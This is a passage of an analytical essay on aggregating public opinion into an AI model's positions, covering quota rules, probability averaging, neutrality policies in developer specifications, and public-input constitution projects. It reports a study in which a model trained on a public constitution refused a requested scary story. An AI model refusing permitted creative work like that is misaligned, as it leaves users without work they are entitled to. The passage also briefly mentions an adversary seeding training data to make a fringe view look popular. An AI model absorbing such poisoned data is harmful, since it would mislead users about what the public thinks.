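This result concerns the worst case, and political agendas may be much easier. A carbon tax has many logical links to energy policy but probably none to the voting age. If two groups of propositions have no links between them, the computer can find the closest position for each group separately and combine them, because the total distance is the sum of the two groups' distances. If 300 propositions divide into 60 unconnected groups of five, each group has at most 32 packages, so the computer has at most 1,920 to check.

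The number of voters matters little, since the computer needs only the vote totals.

Restricting what the model has to decide can also help. If voters rank ten climate policies, finding the closest complete ranking means choosing among 3,628,800 possibilities, while picking only a favourite means choosing among ten. Endriss shows that the same distance-based rule then becomes the Borda rule, which a computer can calculate quickly and which an ideal reward model also follows.

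If an agenda is still too difficult, the developer could use the *average-voter rule*, which Umberto Grandi proposed in 2012. The developer would compare only the packages that voters submitted and pick the one with the smallest total distance to everybody else's. With 1,000 respondents there are at most 1,000 candidates, and the result is consistent as long as the chosen respondent is. Its total distance is at most twice that of the ideal package, which is the consistent package with the smallest total. This is because the voter closest to the ideal package is no further from it than the average voter, so replacing the ideal package with hers can at most double the total. But the model would then have the complete political views of one real person, including any unusual ones.

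*Complexity of Winner Determination* suggests that manipulating premise-based and distance-based procedures through strategic voting is computationally much harder than calculating their results. But the four voters who defeat the tax need only a poll that shows how close the result is.

The developer may find it harder to list the links between propositions than to do the calculation. The calculation guarantees consistency only with the links on the list. Among 300 propositions there are 44,850 pairs and almost 4.5 million groups of three, any of which might be incompatible. If the developer misses a link, the model may contradict itself, and if the developer includes a link that doesn't hold, the model may reject a majority position for no reason. If voters dispute a link, treating it as a constraint settles the dispute before the developer counts any votes.

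## Can the model avoid the problem by withholding positions or reporting how opinion divides?

Every procedure discussed so far either overrules a majority or leaves the model without reasons for its position on the carbon tax. A developer might prefer a model that takes fewer positions. Such a model could stay silent unless agreement is wide, report how opinion divides, or express a different voter's views in each conversation.

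### Staying silent without wide agreement

Suppose the model takes a side on a proposition only when its support exceeds some quota well above half, and otherwise has no position. The quota needed to prevent contradictions depends on *k*, the number of members in the largest minimally inconsistent set on the agenda. Endriss presents a result by Dietrich and List: if the model accepts only propositions that more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of voters accept, its positions are always consistent. The proof is a matter of counting:

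1. Suppose the accepted propositions contradicted one another. They would then include a minimally inconsistent set, which has at most *k* members.
2. More than (*k* − 1)/*k* of voters accept each member, so fewer than 1/*k* reject it.
3. Even if no voter rejects two members, the voters who reject at least one of them add up to less than *k* × 1/*k*, which is less than the whole electorate.
4. Some voter therefore accepts the entire set. But every voter is consistent, so this is impossible.

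In the carbon tax example, the largest such set is {p, q, not-r}, so the quota must be two thirds. Only p passes, with 68 of the 100 votes. The 62 votes for q (the tax would cut emissions faster) and the 65 against r (the government should introduce the tax) fall short. The model would hold that faster cuts are worth higher energy prices, but take no position on whether the tax would achieve them or whether the government should introduce it. If two of the 68 voters changed their minds, the model would have no position on any of the three propositions.

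A lower quota would not guarantee consistency. In Endriss's example, which has 30 voters and an agenda like this one, requiring 21 votes guarantees it but requiring 20 does not. If three groups of ten each reject a different member of {p, q, not-r} and accept the other two, each member gets exactly 20 votes, so a quota of 20 would accept all three even though they are inconsistent.

The quota rises with the length of the argument. If the developer puts the link between p, q and r to a vote, the largest set has four members and the quota rises to three quarters, so the model loses its position on p as well. A policy that depends on ten conditions produces a set of eleven and a quota of about 91%. Few contested claims have that much support. The developer can at least keep one complicated policy from raising the quota for everything else by basing each proposition's quota on the largest minimally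 inconsistent set that contains it.

Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project also used an agreement threshold, though to choose principles rather than positions.

### Positions without their consequences

Under a two-thirds quota, the model can accept both conditions for the tax but have no position on the tax itself, even though everyone agrees that these conditions settle the question. Suppose 70 of 100 voters accept p, 70 accept q, and 40 accept both. Each premise passes the quota, but 40 voters support the tax and 60 oppose it, so neither side passes.

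These positions are consistent but not *deductively closed*, because they leave out a conclusion that follows from them. This matters little on a ballot paper, but in a conversation a user can lead the model from p and q to that conclusion, and the model will then support a tax that 60 voters oppose.

One remedy is to apply the quota first and then add everything that follows from the accepted propositions. The result is still consistent, because the consequences of a consistent set cannot contradict it. Each added position also has the support of more than 1/*k* of voters. Deriving it takes at most *k* − 1 accepted propositions, each of which fewer than 1/*k* of voters reject, so more than 1/*k* of voters accept them all and must accept the conclusion too. In the carbon tax example, the model would support the tax only if more than a third of voters did, but a majority could still oppose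 it, as in the case of 70, 70 and 40. This remedy is close to the premise-based procedure with a higher threshold for the premises, and it also violates independence.

If the developer requires both independence and deductive closure, unanimity is the only quota that avoids contradictions. Suppose the model accepts any proposition that at least 99 of 100 voters accept. If 99 accept p and 99 accept q, as few as 98 may accept both. The model must still accept the conjunction of p and q, because it follows from propositions the model has already accepted. Since the rule treats each proposition separately and applies the same quota to all of them, 98 votes must then be enough for any proposition. Repeating the argument with two groups of 98 lowers the number to 96, and then to 92, 84, 68 and 36. Once 36 votes are enough, a proposition and its negation can both pass.

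A model's collective positions might be required to be consistent and deductively closed, but not complete. On many agendas, any rule that meets this requirement, satisfies independence and preserves unanimous judgments is an *oligarchy*, meaning that the model accepts a proposition exactly when every member of a fixed group of voters does. Each member can therefore veto any position. A dictatorship is an oligarchy with one member. If the developer treats all voters alike, the group has to be the whole electorate. Peter Gärdenfors proved the first general theorem of this kind, for an extremely rich agenda, in *A Representation Theorem for Voting with Logical Consequences* (2006). Dietrich and List extended it to many more agendas in *Judgment Aggregation without Full Rationality* (2008).

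Dietrich and List conclude that allowing incomplete judgments does little to help a group. It would help a model hardly at all, because for nearly any claim, a survey of several thousand people will include someone who rejects it, and that person could keep the model from taking a position. A small oligarchy, such as five economists who must all agree, would let the model take more positions, but the rest of the public would have no influence.

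Developers therefore have to accept either some violation of independence or a model that sometimes declines to draw an obvious conclusion. The second seems tolerable when the model explains why. It could tell the user that most people accept both conditions but most also oppose the tax, which would report public opinion without taking a position.

### Reporting the shares

The model could avoid taking sides by answering that 68% of the public think faster emissions cuts are worth higher energy prices, 62% think a carbon tax would bring faster cuts, and 35% want the government to introduce one. All three statements about opinion are true, so they cannot contradict one another.

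We can also treat the shares as probabilities. A voter who is certain that p is true gives it a probability of 1, and one who is certain that it is false gives it 0, so the average across the 100 voters is 0.68. The averages for q and r are 0.62 and 0.35. Unsure voters can give numbers in between. If each voter's probabilities are *coherent*, meaning that they obey the laws of probability, the averages are coherent too.

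Averaging preserves sums but not always products, which is why it failed in the GDP example. The laws of probability only require certain sums to come out right, such as the probabilities of p and not-p adding up to 1, so averaged probabilities still satisfy them. The probability of r must equal the probability that p and q are both true, which is 0.35. It need not equal 0.68 × 0.62, because views on p and q are not independent here.

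Averaging also keeps independence, because the collective probability of a proposition depends only on the probabilities that voters give to that proposition. The statistician Kevin McConway showed in 1981 that when there are at least three possible states of the world, weighted averages are essentially the only coherent rules that have this property and give zero probability to anything that every voter rules out. A developer who averages probabilities instead of aggregating yes-or-no verdicts can therefore treat all voters equally, settle each proposition separately and still avoid contradictions.

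The inconsistency returns when the model has to turn the probabilities into positions. A user may ask for a yes or no, or an AI agent that handles a company's lobbying may have to decide which petition to sign. If the model accepts every proposition with a probability above 0.5, or even 0.6, it accepts p, q and not-r, which are inconsistent. The threshold has to be two thirds to rule out every contradiction on this agenda, for the same reason that the quota does.

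Philosophers know a version of this problem as the *lottery paradox*. A fair lottery has 100 tickets and one winner, so each ticket has a 99% chance of losing. Someone who believes everything at least 99% likely will believe that each ticket will lose and that one will win. These 101 beliefs form a minimally inconsistent set, so the safe threshold is 100/101, just above 99%. Igor Douven and Jan-Willem Romeijn explored the parallel in *The Discursive Dilemma as a Lottery Paradox* (2007).

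Even without a threshold, the three percentages can mislead. A user who hears that most people accept each reason for a tax but most reject the tax may infer that the public is confused. The model can prevent this by also reporting how the views combine, for example that 33% doubt only that the tax would work. Anyone can calculate such figures from the three percentages here, because r holds exactly when p and q both do. On most topics, the developer would need to survey the same people on all the questions.

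Reporting a poll result also doesn't answer the user's question. A user who asks whether a carbon tax would cut emissions needs evidence about the tax's effects, but the 62% figure is only evidence of what voters think. If economists had strong evidence against the majority view, a model that reported only the poll would leave the user worse informed.

### Expressing one voter's views at a time

A model that must take sides could adopt the views of a randomly chosen survey respondent. The developer's system would draw one respondent at the start of each conversation, and the model would hold all her views until the conversation ended. The model's views would be consistent within a conversation because hers are. Over many conversations, the model would accept p 68% of the time, q 62% of the time and r 35% of the time, matching the share of the public that accepts each.

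A model that matched these shares by answering each question separately would contradict itself in about 48% of conversations, as the discussion of preference training showed. Picking one voter at random for each conversation and giving that voter's answer to every question removes those contradictions.

Nobody can gain by lying under this procedure. A respondent's answers matter only if the system draws her, and in that case honest answers give her exactly the model she wants. Allan Gibbard proved a related theorem in 1977: when voters rank three or more options, the only methods that never reward lying and never choose an option that everybody ranks below some other are those that pick a voter by lottery and adopt her first choice. The procedure is fair because everyone has the same chance of being drawn, but within each conversation it is a dictatorship, which is why it can satisfy conditions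 that no fair rule without a lottery could meet.

The contradictions would then occur between conversations rather than within them. In two conversations, the model would give opposite answers on the carbon tax 45.5% of the time. A user who asked about p and q on Monday and about the tax on Tuesday would be just as likely to get inconsistent answers. The developer could assign each user a permanent voter, but then some users would always talk to a supporter of the tax and others to an opponent, without being able to choose which.

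With a lottery, a view that one respondent in a thousand holds would appear in about a thousand of every million conversations, even if most people find it repellent. A lottery would also treat identical cases differently when models moderate posts or screen applications. Under OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec, a model should instead apply the same reasoning and standards to similar situations (OpenAI, 2025).

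Users would also soon ask about issues the survey didn't cover. If the drawn voter never answered a question about nuclear power, the model would have to guess her view, and the guess might contradict something she did say.

### What developers and governments require now

The leading developers already tell their models to hold back on political questions, but they justify this by citing the user's right to form an opinion, not any problem with majorities.

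OpenAI replaced its Model Spec in October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that under the new version the model can take a side when a user asks it to but should otherwise approach questions objectively. OpenAI concedes that its models don't yet fully follow the document. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

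In the October 2025 version, objectivity on factual questions meant emphasising the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should generally present the relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance, but it should clearly condemn fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery. A sample reply on whether to raise taxes on the wealthy sets out arguments on both sides and doesn't choose between them. But the model could not just stay silent, because OpenAI counted refusing to engage with controversial topics as a way of steering users.

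These rules treat the propositions on the carbon tax agenda differently, since q is mainly a factual question and p mainly a moral one. If the evidence supports q, the model can affirm q and describe both sides on p and r without contradicting itself. The same is true of any model that takes sides only on established facts, because true statements are always compatible.

However, facts can have political consequences. Suppose the evidence showed that the tax would not cut emissions faster. Given the agreed link, the government should then not introduce the tax. A model that still gave a balanced answer on the tax would be treating the question as open even though its own factual position had settled it. Real disputes are rarely this simple, so the model has some room to stay balanced, but that room shrinks as the evidence settles more of the premises.

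The 2025 document also required the model to give each position attention in proportion to its acceptance and its evidential support. If acceptance alone decided the proportions, the model's separate replies would lean towards yes on p, yes on q and no on the tax. The model would assert nothing inconsistent, but a user who took the emphasis as a hint would adopt all three positions, which are inconsistent.

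In OpenAI's sample reply to a user who insisted that the model pick a side, the model flips an imaginary coin, which lands on yes. If the model flipped a separate fair coin for each of p, q and r, its answers would contradict each other half the time.

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says Claude should offer balanced perspectives where relevant and be wary of promoting its own views, because it talks to so many people that nudging them could have an outsized effect on society. Claude may share its views or decline to reveal them, but giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy counts as "epistemic cowardice" and violates its standards of honesty. A developer that followed this principle could let a model openly decline to give its position, but not conceal that position with evasive answers. In a 2026 update on elections, Anthropic also describes training Claude to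 treat political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and analytical rigour.

Both companies have published tests of their models. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) sets the goal that ChatGPT should have no political bias. A press report, *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, describes the behaviours the test targets: voicing personal political opinions, amplifying a user's emotional language and covering contested topics from one side. The report criticises OpenAI for never defining bias, although OpenAI presents its work as including an operational definition.

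Anthropic's test compares a model's replies to pairs of requests that approach a topic from opposing political sides. KnowTechie reports scores for even-handedness of 94% and 95% for two Claude models of 2025, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Claude models did the grading, so Anthropic repeated part of the test with GPT-5 as the grader. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, which covers 250 of the prompts, the two graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed, though Claude did not, when one reply seemed helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

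These tests check for slant in how a model treats a topic. They are not designed to catch contradictions between topics, so a model could do well on emissions, energy prices and the carbon tax separately even if its answers on the three were inconsistent as a set.

Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's announcement of its test to the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI". Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directs federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Developers of those models must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into the output unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. The order does not cover consumer products. If a developer trained a model on majority positions and sold it to a federal agency, it would presumably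 have to disclose those positions, even though they came from the public.

### Asking both sides whether an answer is fair

Companies currently judge neutrality themselves, usually with another model as the grader, but the public could judge it instead. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes a standard called *maximum equal approval*. On a controversial question, the model should give an answer that the same percentage of people on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, and that percentage should be as high as possible. A survey can test this directly, and a developer could then train a second model to predict people's responses, much as developers train reward models.

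Stray rejects two simpler goals. Objectivity is too vague, because a text can mislead through omission or framing even when every fact is correct. Training a model to have no effect on people's opinions would be worse, because the model would have to hide good arguments from anyone they might persuade.

An invented survey about the carbon tax shows how the standard works:

| Reply | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve |
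|---|---|---|
| Argues against the tax | 15% | 85% |
| Says only that people disagree | 50% | 50% |
| Sets out each side's best case | 66% | 62% |

If approval must be exactly equal, the uninformative second reply wins. But Stray also describes the goal as the highest level of approval that all sides can reach at once. On that reading, the third reply wins, with 62%. This version seems better because both sides prefer the third reply to the second.

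This departs from majority rule, because the 35 supporters count for as much as the 65 opponents. Stray bases it on equal respect for the people who hold the views, not on the views being equally good. People can approve a reply without agreeing with it, as long as they find their own view fairly represented. The model can therefore give widely approved answers about p, q and r without taking a position on any of them, so it doesn't contradict itself.

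Still, the developer has to decide which groups count as sides. The obvious sides for a carbon tax, supporters and opponents, group together people with different reasons. Of the 65 opponents, 33 object only that the tax would not work, so a reply that presented opposition purely as a complaint about energy prices would leave out the reason about half of them have. Treating each combination of views on p and q as its own side would fix this and produce four groups. Stray suspects that three to five groups may be the practical limit, but a policy with three premises has eight possible combinations.

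High approval may also be out of reach. Committed people on both sides see even careful, balanced reporting as biased against them, which psychologists call the *hostile media effect*. Stray suggests that the best possible answer on whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might win only 20% approval from each side. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* reports a gap between liberals' and conservatives' approval of leading models, so these models are also some way from equal approval.

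### Models that judge and debate

A model that answers questions neutrally may still take sides in other work. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, tested this with about 900 questions on which people disagree, including moral dilemmas, political controversies, social norms and matters of taste. Each question had two possible answers. The researchers put five models, among them GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, in three roles:

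- As *answer generators*, the models agreed, disagreed or called the question debatable.
- As *judges*, they compared two short texts that argued for opposite answers, or scored each text separately from 0 to 10.
- As *debaters*, two copies of a model argued for opposite answers, and a third read the transcript and decided who had won.

The models could remain neutral in every role, for example by declaring a tie. They were fairly neutral when answering directly, but all were much more likely to take a side when judging or debating. In an initial trial without the neutral option, GPT-4o often picked a side even when answering directly.

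Choosing the better of two essays isn't quite the same as agreeing with it, and a human judge of a school debate also has to name a winner. The researchers told judges to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, and found that the judges gave priority to the quality of the reasoning and presentation. When the texts were very short and left little to assess, judges became extremely neutral. So part of the effect may reflect differences between the essays. But judges in the debates tended to keep their initial stance whichever models were debating, which is harder to explain by the quality of the arguments.

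The models are old, and newer ones may behave differently. The result matters mainly because developers use models as judges in training. If the judge regularly picks the essay in favour of a carbon tax, the model in training will learn to favour the tax, even though the judge would have given a user a balanced answer. A developer who wants a neutral model therefore has to check the judge's choices as well as the finished model's replies.

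### Who decides which questions are disputed?

A neutral model needs some way to tell disputed questions from settled ones. OpenAI's 2025 document called for a plain answer where there was no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective, and a balanced answer otherwise. Deciding that an opposing view is not valid means taking a position against it.

Stray considers deciding which views to include the hardest part of the proposal. A model that always presented the best case for a flat earth would be tiresome, but one that never did couldn't help a user who believed the earth was flat and wanted to test that belief. Stray would include a view if many people hold it or if it affects many people, with a cutoff that depends on context. An adversary could exploit this rule by adding text to a model's training data that makes a fringe view look popular.

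The model's answer also depends on whose disagreement the developer counts. The public in the example divides 62 to 38 on whether a carbon tax would cut emissions faster, while economists might be close to unanimous. The model gives both views if the developer goes by the public, but if the developer goes by the economists, it tells 38% of the public that they are wrong and rejects the most common objection to the tax.

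Although a numerical cutoff looks more impartial, it can still produce contradictory positions. For most of the questions that had suitable data on human answers, Radharapu and colleagues counted a question as lacking consensus if no answer had more than 70% support. By that standard, all three carbon tax propositions are disputed. But a developer who treated everything above 70% as settled would be applying a quota rule, and would need to check that the quota was high enough to prevent contradictions on the agenda. Suppose a policy is right exactly when three conditions all hold. A different quarter of voters rejects each condition, and the remaining quarter accepts all three. Each condition then has 75% support, but only the last quarter supports the policy and 75% oppose it. All four majority positions would count as settled, although they cannot all be right.

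## How do constitutions and specifications based on public input handle conflicting principles?

Developers who have asked the public to help steer a model have mostly asked about general principles of conduct, such as honesty and balance, rather than policies such as a carbon tax. These principles can also conflict. In the main projects so far, the public has helped choose the principles, but the trained model, the company or an automated editing process has resolved conflicts between them.

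In the first project, described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, recruited 1,002 American adults to help write a *public constitution*, a list of principles drawn from public input that a developer uses to train a model. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and geography, except that everyone in it already knew something about generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online platform, to agree with, disagree with or pass on short statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". After voting on at least 30 statements, they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275.

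Polis also sorts participants into groups that vote alike. Here it found two, one almost twice as large as the other. To avoid adopting statements that only one group liked, Huang and colleagues gave each statement *s* a score for *group-aware consensus*, which multiplies the shares of the two groups, A and B, that agree with it:

GAC(*s*) = P(agree | A, *s*) × P(agree | B, *s*)

A statement scores 0.765 if 90% of one group and 85% of the other accept it. If everyone in the larger group accepts a statement but only 70% of the smaller group do, it scores 0.70, even though about 89% of all participants agree with it.

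The researchers took statements from the highest score down until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number they had counted in Anthropic's existing constitution. This put the cut-off score at 0.723. After merging similar statements, they had 75 principles, which Sana and colleagues later used to compare models.

### Could the chosen principles contradict one another?

Each statement qualified on its own score, so the method comes close to satisfying independence, although votes on other statements affect which group a person belongs to. Rules of this kind can produce contradictory sets of statements.

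Huang and colleagues did not calculate how well their cut-off protects against this, but we can work it out. A product of two shares cannot exceed either share, so at least 72.3% of each group accepts every selected statement. This is more than two thirds, so by the quota proof in the previous section, no three selected statements can contradict one another if voters are consistent. It is less than three quarters, so that proof alone doesn't rule out a contradiction among four. But if support is as low as 72.3% in one group, it must be 100% in the other, which makes contradictions harder to produce:

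1. Suppose that some of the selected statements contradict one another. No consistent voter accepts them all. Within each group, the shares of people who don't accept each statement must therefore add up to at least 100%. Over the two groups, the total is at least 200 percentage points.
2. If shares *a* and *b* of the groups accept a statement, it contributes (1 − *a*) + (1 − *b*) to this total. Since *a* × *b* is at least 0.723, the contribution is largest when *a* and *b* are both about 85%. It is then just under 30 points.
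3. Six statements contribute less than 180 points, so no six selected statements can contradict one another.
4. Seven can. If a different seventh of each group rejects each statement, all seven have the support of six sevenths of both groups and score about 0.735.

The researchers didn't plan this protection; they set the cut-off to match the length of another document. The protection also depends on the number of groups. With the same cut-off, a contradiction would need only four statements if Polis had treated the public as one group, and ten if it had found three groups.

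The scores are also only estimates. Each participant voted on about 34 statements. If the votes were spread evenly, each of the 275 statements received about 139, roughly 50 of them from the smaller group. An 85% share in that group would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so some statements may have qualified by luck. And if Polis showed people statements at random, only about 15 participants voted on any pair of statements, and about two on any set of three. The researchers could not have measured how many people accepted several principles together, which a developer needs to know to detect a contradiction.

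In the carbon tax example, a constitution chosen this way would avoid the contradictory majorities by omitting every proposition involved. If the 35 supporters of the tax form one group and the 65 opponents the other, the proposition that faster cuts in emissions are worth higher energy prices scores 0.51, because all the supporters and 51% of the opponents accept it. The claim that the tax would cut emissions faster scores 0.42. Support for the tax and opposition to it both score zero.

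Huang and colleagues give two examples of real statements that conflicted and likewise failed for lack of consensus. One would have the AI put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other would have it put individual liberty above collective welfare. Because these directly contradict each other, even simple majority voting would never accept both if voters were consistent. The harder case is a set of three or more popular statements that conflict only when taken together.

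### Principles that conflict only in use

Most conflicting principles are logically compatible and conflict only in some situations. A model can be both helpful and harmless until somebody asks it for help with something harmful. Vote counts cannot reveal such a conflict, because a voter can consistently accept both principles.

The researchers' rewording probably made these conflicts more common. Participants voted on statements such as "AI should be respectful". For training, the researchers turned this into an instruction to choose the response that is "most respectful", and reworded nearly all the others the same way. A reply can easily be creative and factual enough to satisfy most people, but instructions to choose the most creative reply and the most factual reply will often favour different ones.

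In Constitutional AI, the training method, a language model compares two replies using one principle drawn at random from the list, so it does not weigh the principles against one another. Many such comparisons take the place of human ratings. If a user requests a horror story, one comparison may favor the less scary reply and another the more creative one. In effect, training averages these judgments, so a value has more influence if more principles express it. Distance-based rules are sensitive to repetition in the same way. Huang and colleagues merged duplicates partly because of this sensitivity. Anthropic's own constitution, which they used for comparison, contains the word "harmless" six times.

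The researchers say that choosing between conflicting principles will need much more human input, and acknowledge leaving "the question of trade-offs up to the model". For example, when they asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on the public constitution declined, although that constitution also told it to be creative and as helpful as possible. The model trained on Anthropic's constitution wrote the story.

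Under the public constitution, the model should also give balanced information on all sides and keep closely to the facts. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model answered no and explained the evidence. When asked whether climate change is real, it answered that it did not make such judgments, then reported an overwhelming scientific consensus that climate change is real. Both questions have well-established answers, but the model handled the tension between balance and accuracy differently each time.

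Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one based on public input and the other written by Anthropic. The models scored almost the same on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and human raters found little difference in their helpfulness or harmlessness. On a test of social stereotypes, the model trained on the public constitution was less biased in all nine categories, including disability, which one of that constitution's principles mentions.

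Surprisingly, public input did not bring the model's political opinions closer to the public's. On questions from American opinion surveys, the public model's answers were two to three percentage points less representative of every group, from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this is because the model followed its principles on impartiality and declined more often to give an opinion. When Americans could choose how a model should behave, they apparently preferred one that stayed out of politics to one that shared their views. If so, a developer who wants to adopt majority positions would also need public support for the model taking positions at all.

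### How much the organisers decided

The organisers of a public vote influence both the principles and the conflicts among them. Huang and colleagues started the voting with 21 statements of their own, because participants in trial runs had been confused without examples. Seven of the 21 came directly from ideas in Anthropic's constitution. The researchers think their statements probably made no material difference, since they were a small part of the 275 statements.

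At least nine of the 21 seed statements appear in the final constitution, either alone or merged with similar statements. They include the principles against torture and slavery, against threatening language, and in favour of being as helpful as possible. The seeds about marginalised communities, historical injustice, free speech and democracy do not appear. Participants voted for all the seeds that were included, and might have proposed the same ideas anyway, but a seed statement was far more likely to reach the final list than a participant's. The two conflicting statements about liberty and the common good were also seeds, so the organisers had written both sides of that disagreement.

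Moderators also made substantive judgments. For example, they removed a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity because a constitution could not give the model that ability.

Merging statements created another problem. If 85% of each group accepts one statement and 85% accepts another, as few as 70% may accept both. A principle that combines the two could then score as low as 0.49, although each statement alone scores about 0.72. One final principle joins three proposals: to encourage the common good, to inspire peaceful dialogue and to help communities flourish. Nobody voted on the combined version, so the calculation about seven statements applies only to the statements before they were merged.

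These choices were hard to avoid. Without moderation, participants would have had to vote on hundreds of duplicates, and without merging, popular ideas would have gained extra weight by being repeated. The researchers published their data and the reasons for their decisions, so others can test how much different choices would have changed the list.

### Amending a company's specification

OpenAI used public opinion to look for amendments to a specification it had already written. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reported that pilot studies with about 1,000 people had led to some changes by February 2025. In August 2025, its *Collective alignment* reported the results of a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of whom lived in the United States. All participants could read English, but they could explain their answers in their own language.

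Participants each saw between 5 and 20 invented prompts on subjects where people might reasonably want different behaviour from a model. For each prompt, they ranked four replies, explained their ranking, and rated or wrote criteria for a good reply. They did not read the Model Spec. OpenAI had chosen the prompts and used language models to write the replies, so participants could rank only the approaches in those four replies.

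OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with these rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI warns that the Model Spec leaves much open to interpretation, so the rankings depend partly on which model ranks the replies.

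The company turned disagreements into proposed amendments in two ways:

- In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements and suggested new wording. It then kept the suggestions that brought the rankings under the Model Spec closer to the participants' rankings.
- In the other version, a researcher read the responses and drafted amendments, and a reasoning model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. This was slower but caught subtler points, such as how people wanted the model to handle an indirect sign of suicidal intent.

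The automated version could favor contradictory specifications. Suppose the carbon tax voters judge replies on each of the three propositions separately. A specification that follows all three majorities agrees with the voters 65% of the time on average. The best consistent specification, which denies that the tax would cut emissions faster, agrees with them 57% of the time. Selecting by agreement alone would therefore favor the contradictory one. A reviewer might notice the contradiction in a written specification, but it would be much harder to find among a reward model's scores.

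OpenAI's internal reviewers made the final decisions, considering the public's preferences alongside safety policy, planned product changes, and risks that the survey could not measure. Proposals about rules near the top of the company's hierarchy were less likely to succeed. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) distinguishes platform-level rules from defaults that users or developers may override.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) summarizes the results and includes proposals that OpenAI adopted and others that it did not. OpenAI adopted a clarification that the model may write political content for a broad audience about any topic, politician or party, as long as the content does not exploit the characteristics of particular people or groups to manipulate them. Many participants also wanted more political content tailored to specific audiences, but OpenAI declined because this risked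 targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share of participants supported allowing erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle but postponed the change to do more work on safeguards first.

In the last two cases, the company decided how to weigh a popular preference against a competing concern. That may have been wise, because a million tailored leaflets could affect an election even though a single one looks harmless to someone ranking four replies. But the participants could not weigh that risk, because the survey asked about each reply in isolation. OpenAI lists this among the study's limitations, and adds that it did not check the final proposals with the participants. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* said that the company was investing in public feedback mechanisms such as this one.

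### Keeping the criteria that fit together

The survey also recorded what people wanted from each reply. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published about 15,000 criteria for 986 of the prompts. For each prompt, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add and rate their own.

The full version of the dataset keeps all the usable criteria, including those that conflict. For the core version, a language model, with some human review, merged similar criteria and selected up to four of the most highly rated that didn't conflict with one another. No other project here comes as close to having a procedure for removing contradictions.

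One prompt is about whether a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) would help the US economy. On average, participants rated two criteria positively: that the model should set out both sides so that users can reach their own conclusion, and that it should set out both sides to reach *its* own conclusion. The core version keeps only the first. On this prompt, the editing therefore helped determine whether the model should have a default stance.

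Choosing the highest-rated criteria that fit together resembles the sequential priority rules described earlier, with criteria ordered by how strongly people rated them. In the carbon tax example, this method would keep the two largest majorities and leave out the claim that the tax would cut emissions faster. However, an editor who compared criteria only in pairs would find no conflict and would keep all three.

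Removing the conflicting criteria seems to have had little effect on accuracy. Hitzig and colleagues asked 982 people to rank new replies to 140 of the prompts. With either version, people preferred the higher-scoring reply a little over 60% of the time. When the researchers combined everyone's rankings, the full version matched the resulting order on 75% of pairs and the core version on 76%. The two versions agreed on about 90% of pairs.

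Individual participants can still have a large influence on the full version. Participants wrote some criteria themselves, and no one else saw these, so each criterion was rated only by its author. The scoring method multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of its number of raters, so a criterion that its author rates 10 counts for more than one that 16 people rate 4.9 on average.

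The language model's judgments of compatibility are also debatable. One core list concerns a parent who wants to talk to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. It requires a reply to keep a neutral tone and avoid personal opinions, but also to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. OpenAI's graders credited two models' replies with doing both. Many people who reject this moral claim on religious grounds would not consider such a reply neutral. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

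Even a perfect core list would guarantee consistency only within one prompt. The criteria for a question about basic income come from the people who saw that question, and nobody checked whether those criteria are consistent with the ones for a question about taxes or unemployment.

### Judging principles separately or together

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) proposed Grounded Constitutional AI, a way to build a constitution from what people have already written. It combines the reasons raters gave for preferring one reply to another, which emphasise direct and correct answers, with people's general statements of how AI should behave, which more often mention tone, safety and fairness. A language model rewrites these texts as principles, software groups similar ones, and the language model summarises each group. The system then selects five principles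 from each of the two sources.

This process does not require wide agreement or check for conflicts. For the general statements, the software is designed to keep different groups' values represented, even those with few supporters. It then favours groups of statements that are close in meaning, but a few people saying nearly the same thing is not evidence that the rest of the public agrees. Bell and colleagues say that these scores do not measure support, and that the result is only a candidate constitution that the people concerned should discuss and ratify.

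To test it, they compared their constitution with one that a language model had inferred from raters' choices alone, without their reasons. In one survey, 51 people compared the complete constitutions:

| Question | Prefer the new constitution | Prefer the other | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which would you personally prefer? | 41 | 10 | 0 |
| Which should govern AI for the US population? | 40 | 10 | 1 |
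| Which has the stronger moral grounding? | 43 | 2 | 6 |
| Which is more coherent? | 25 | 9 | 16 |

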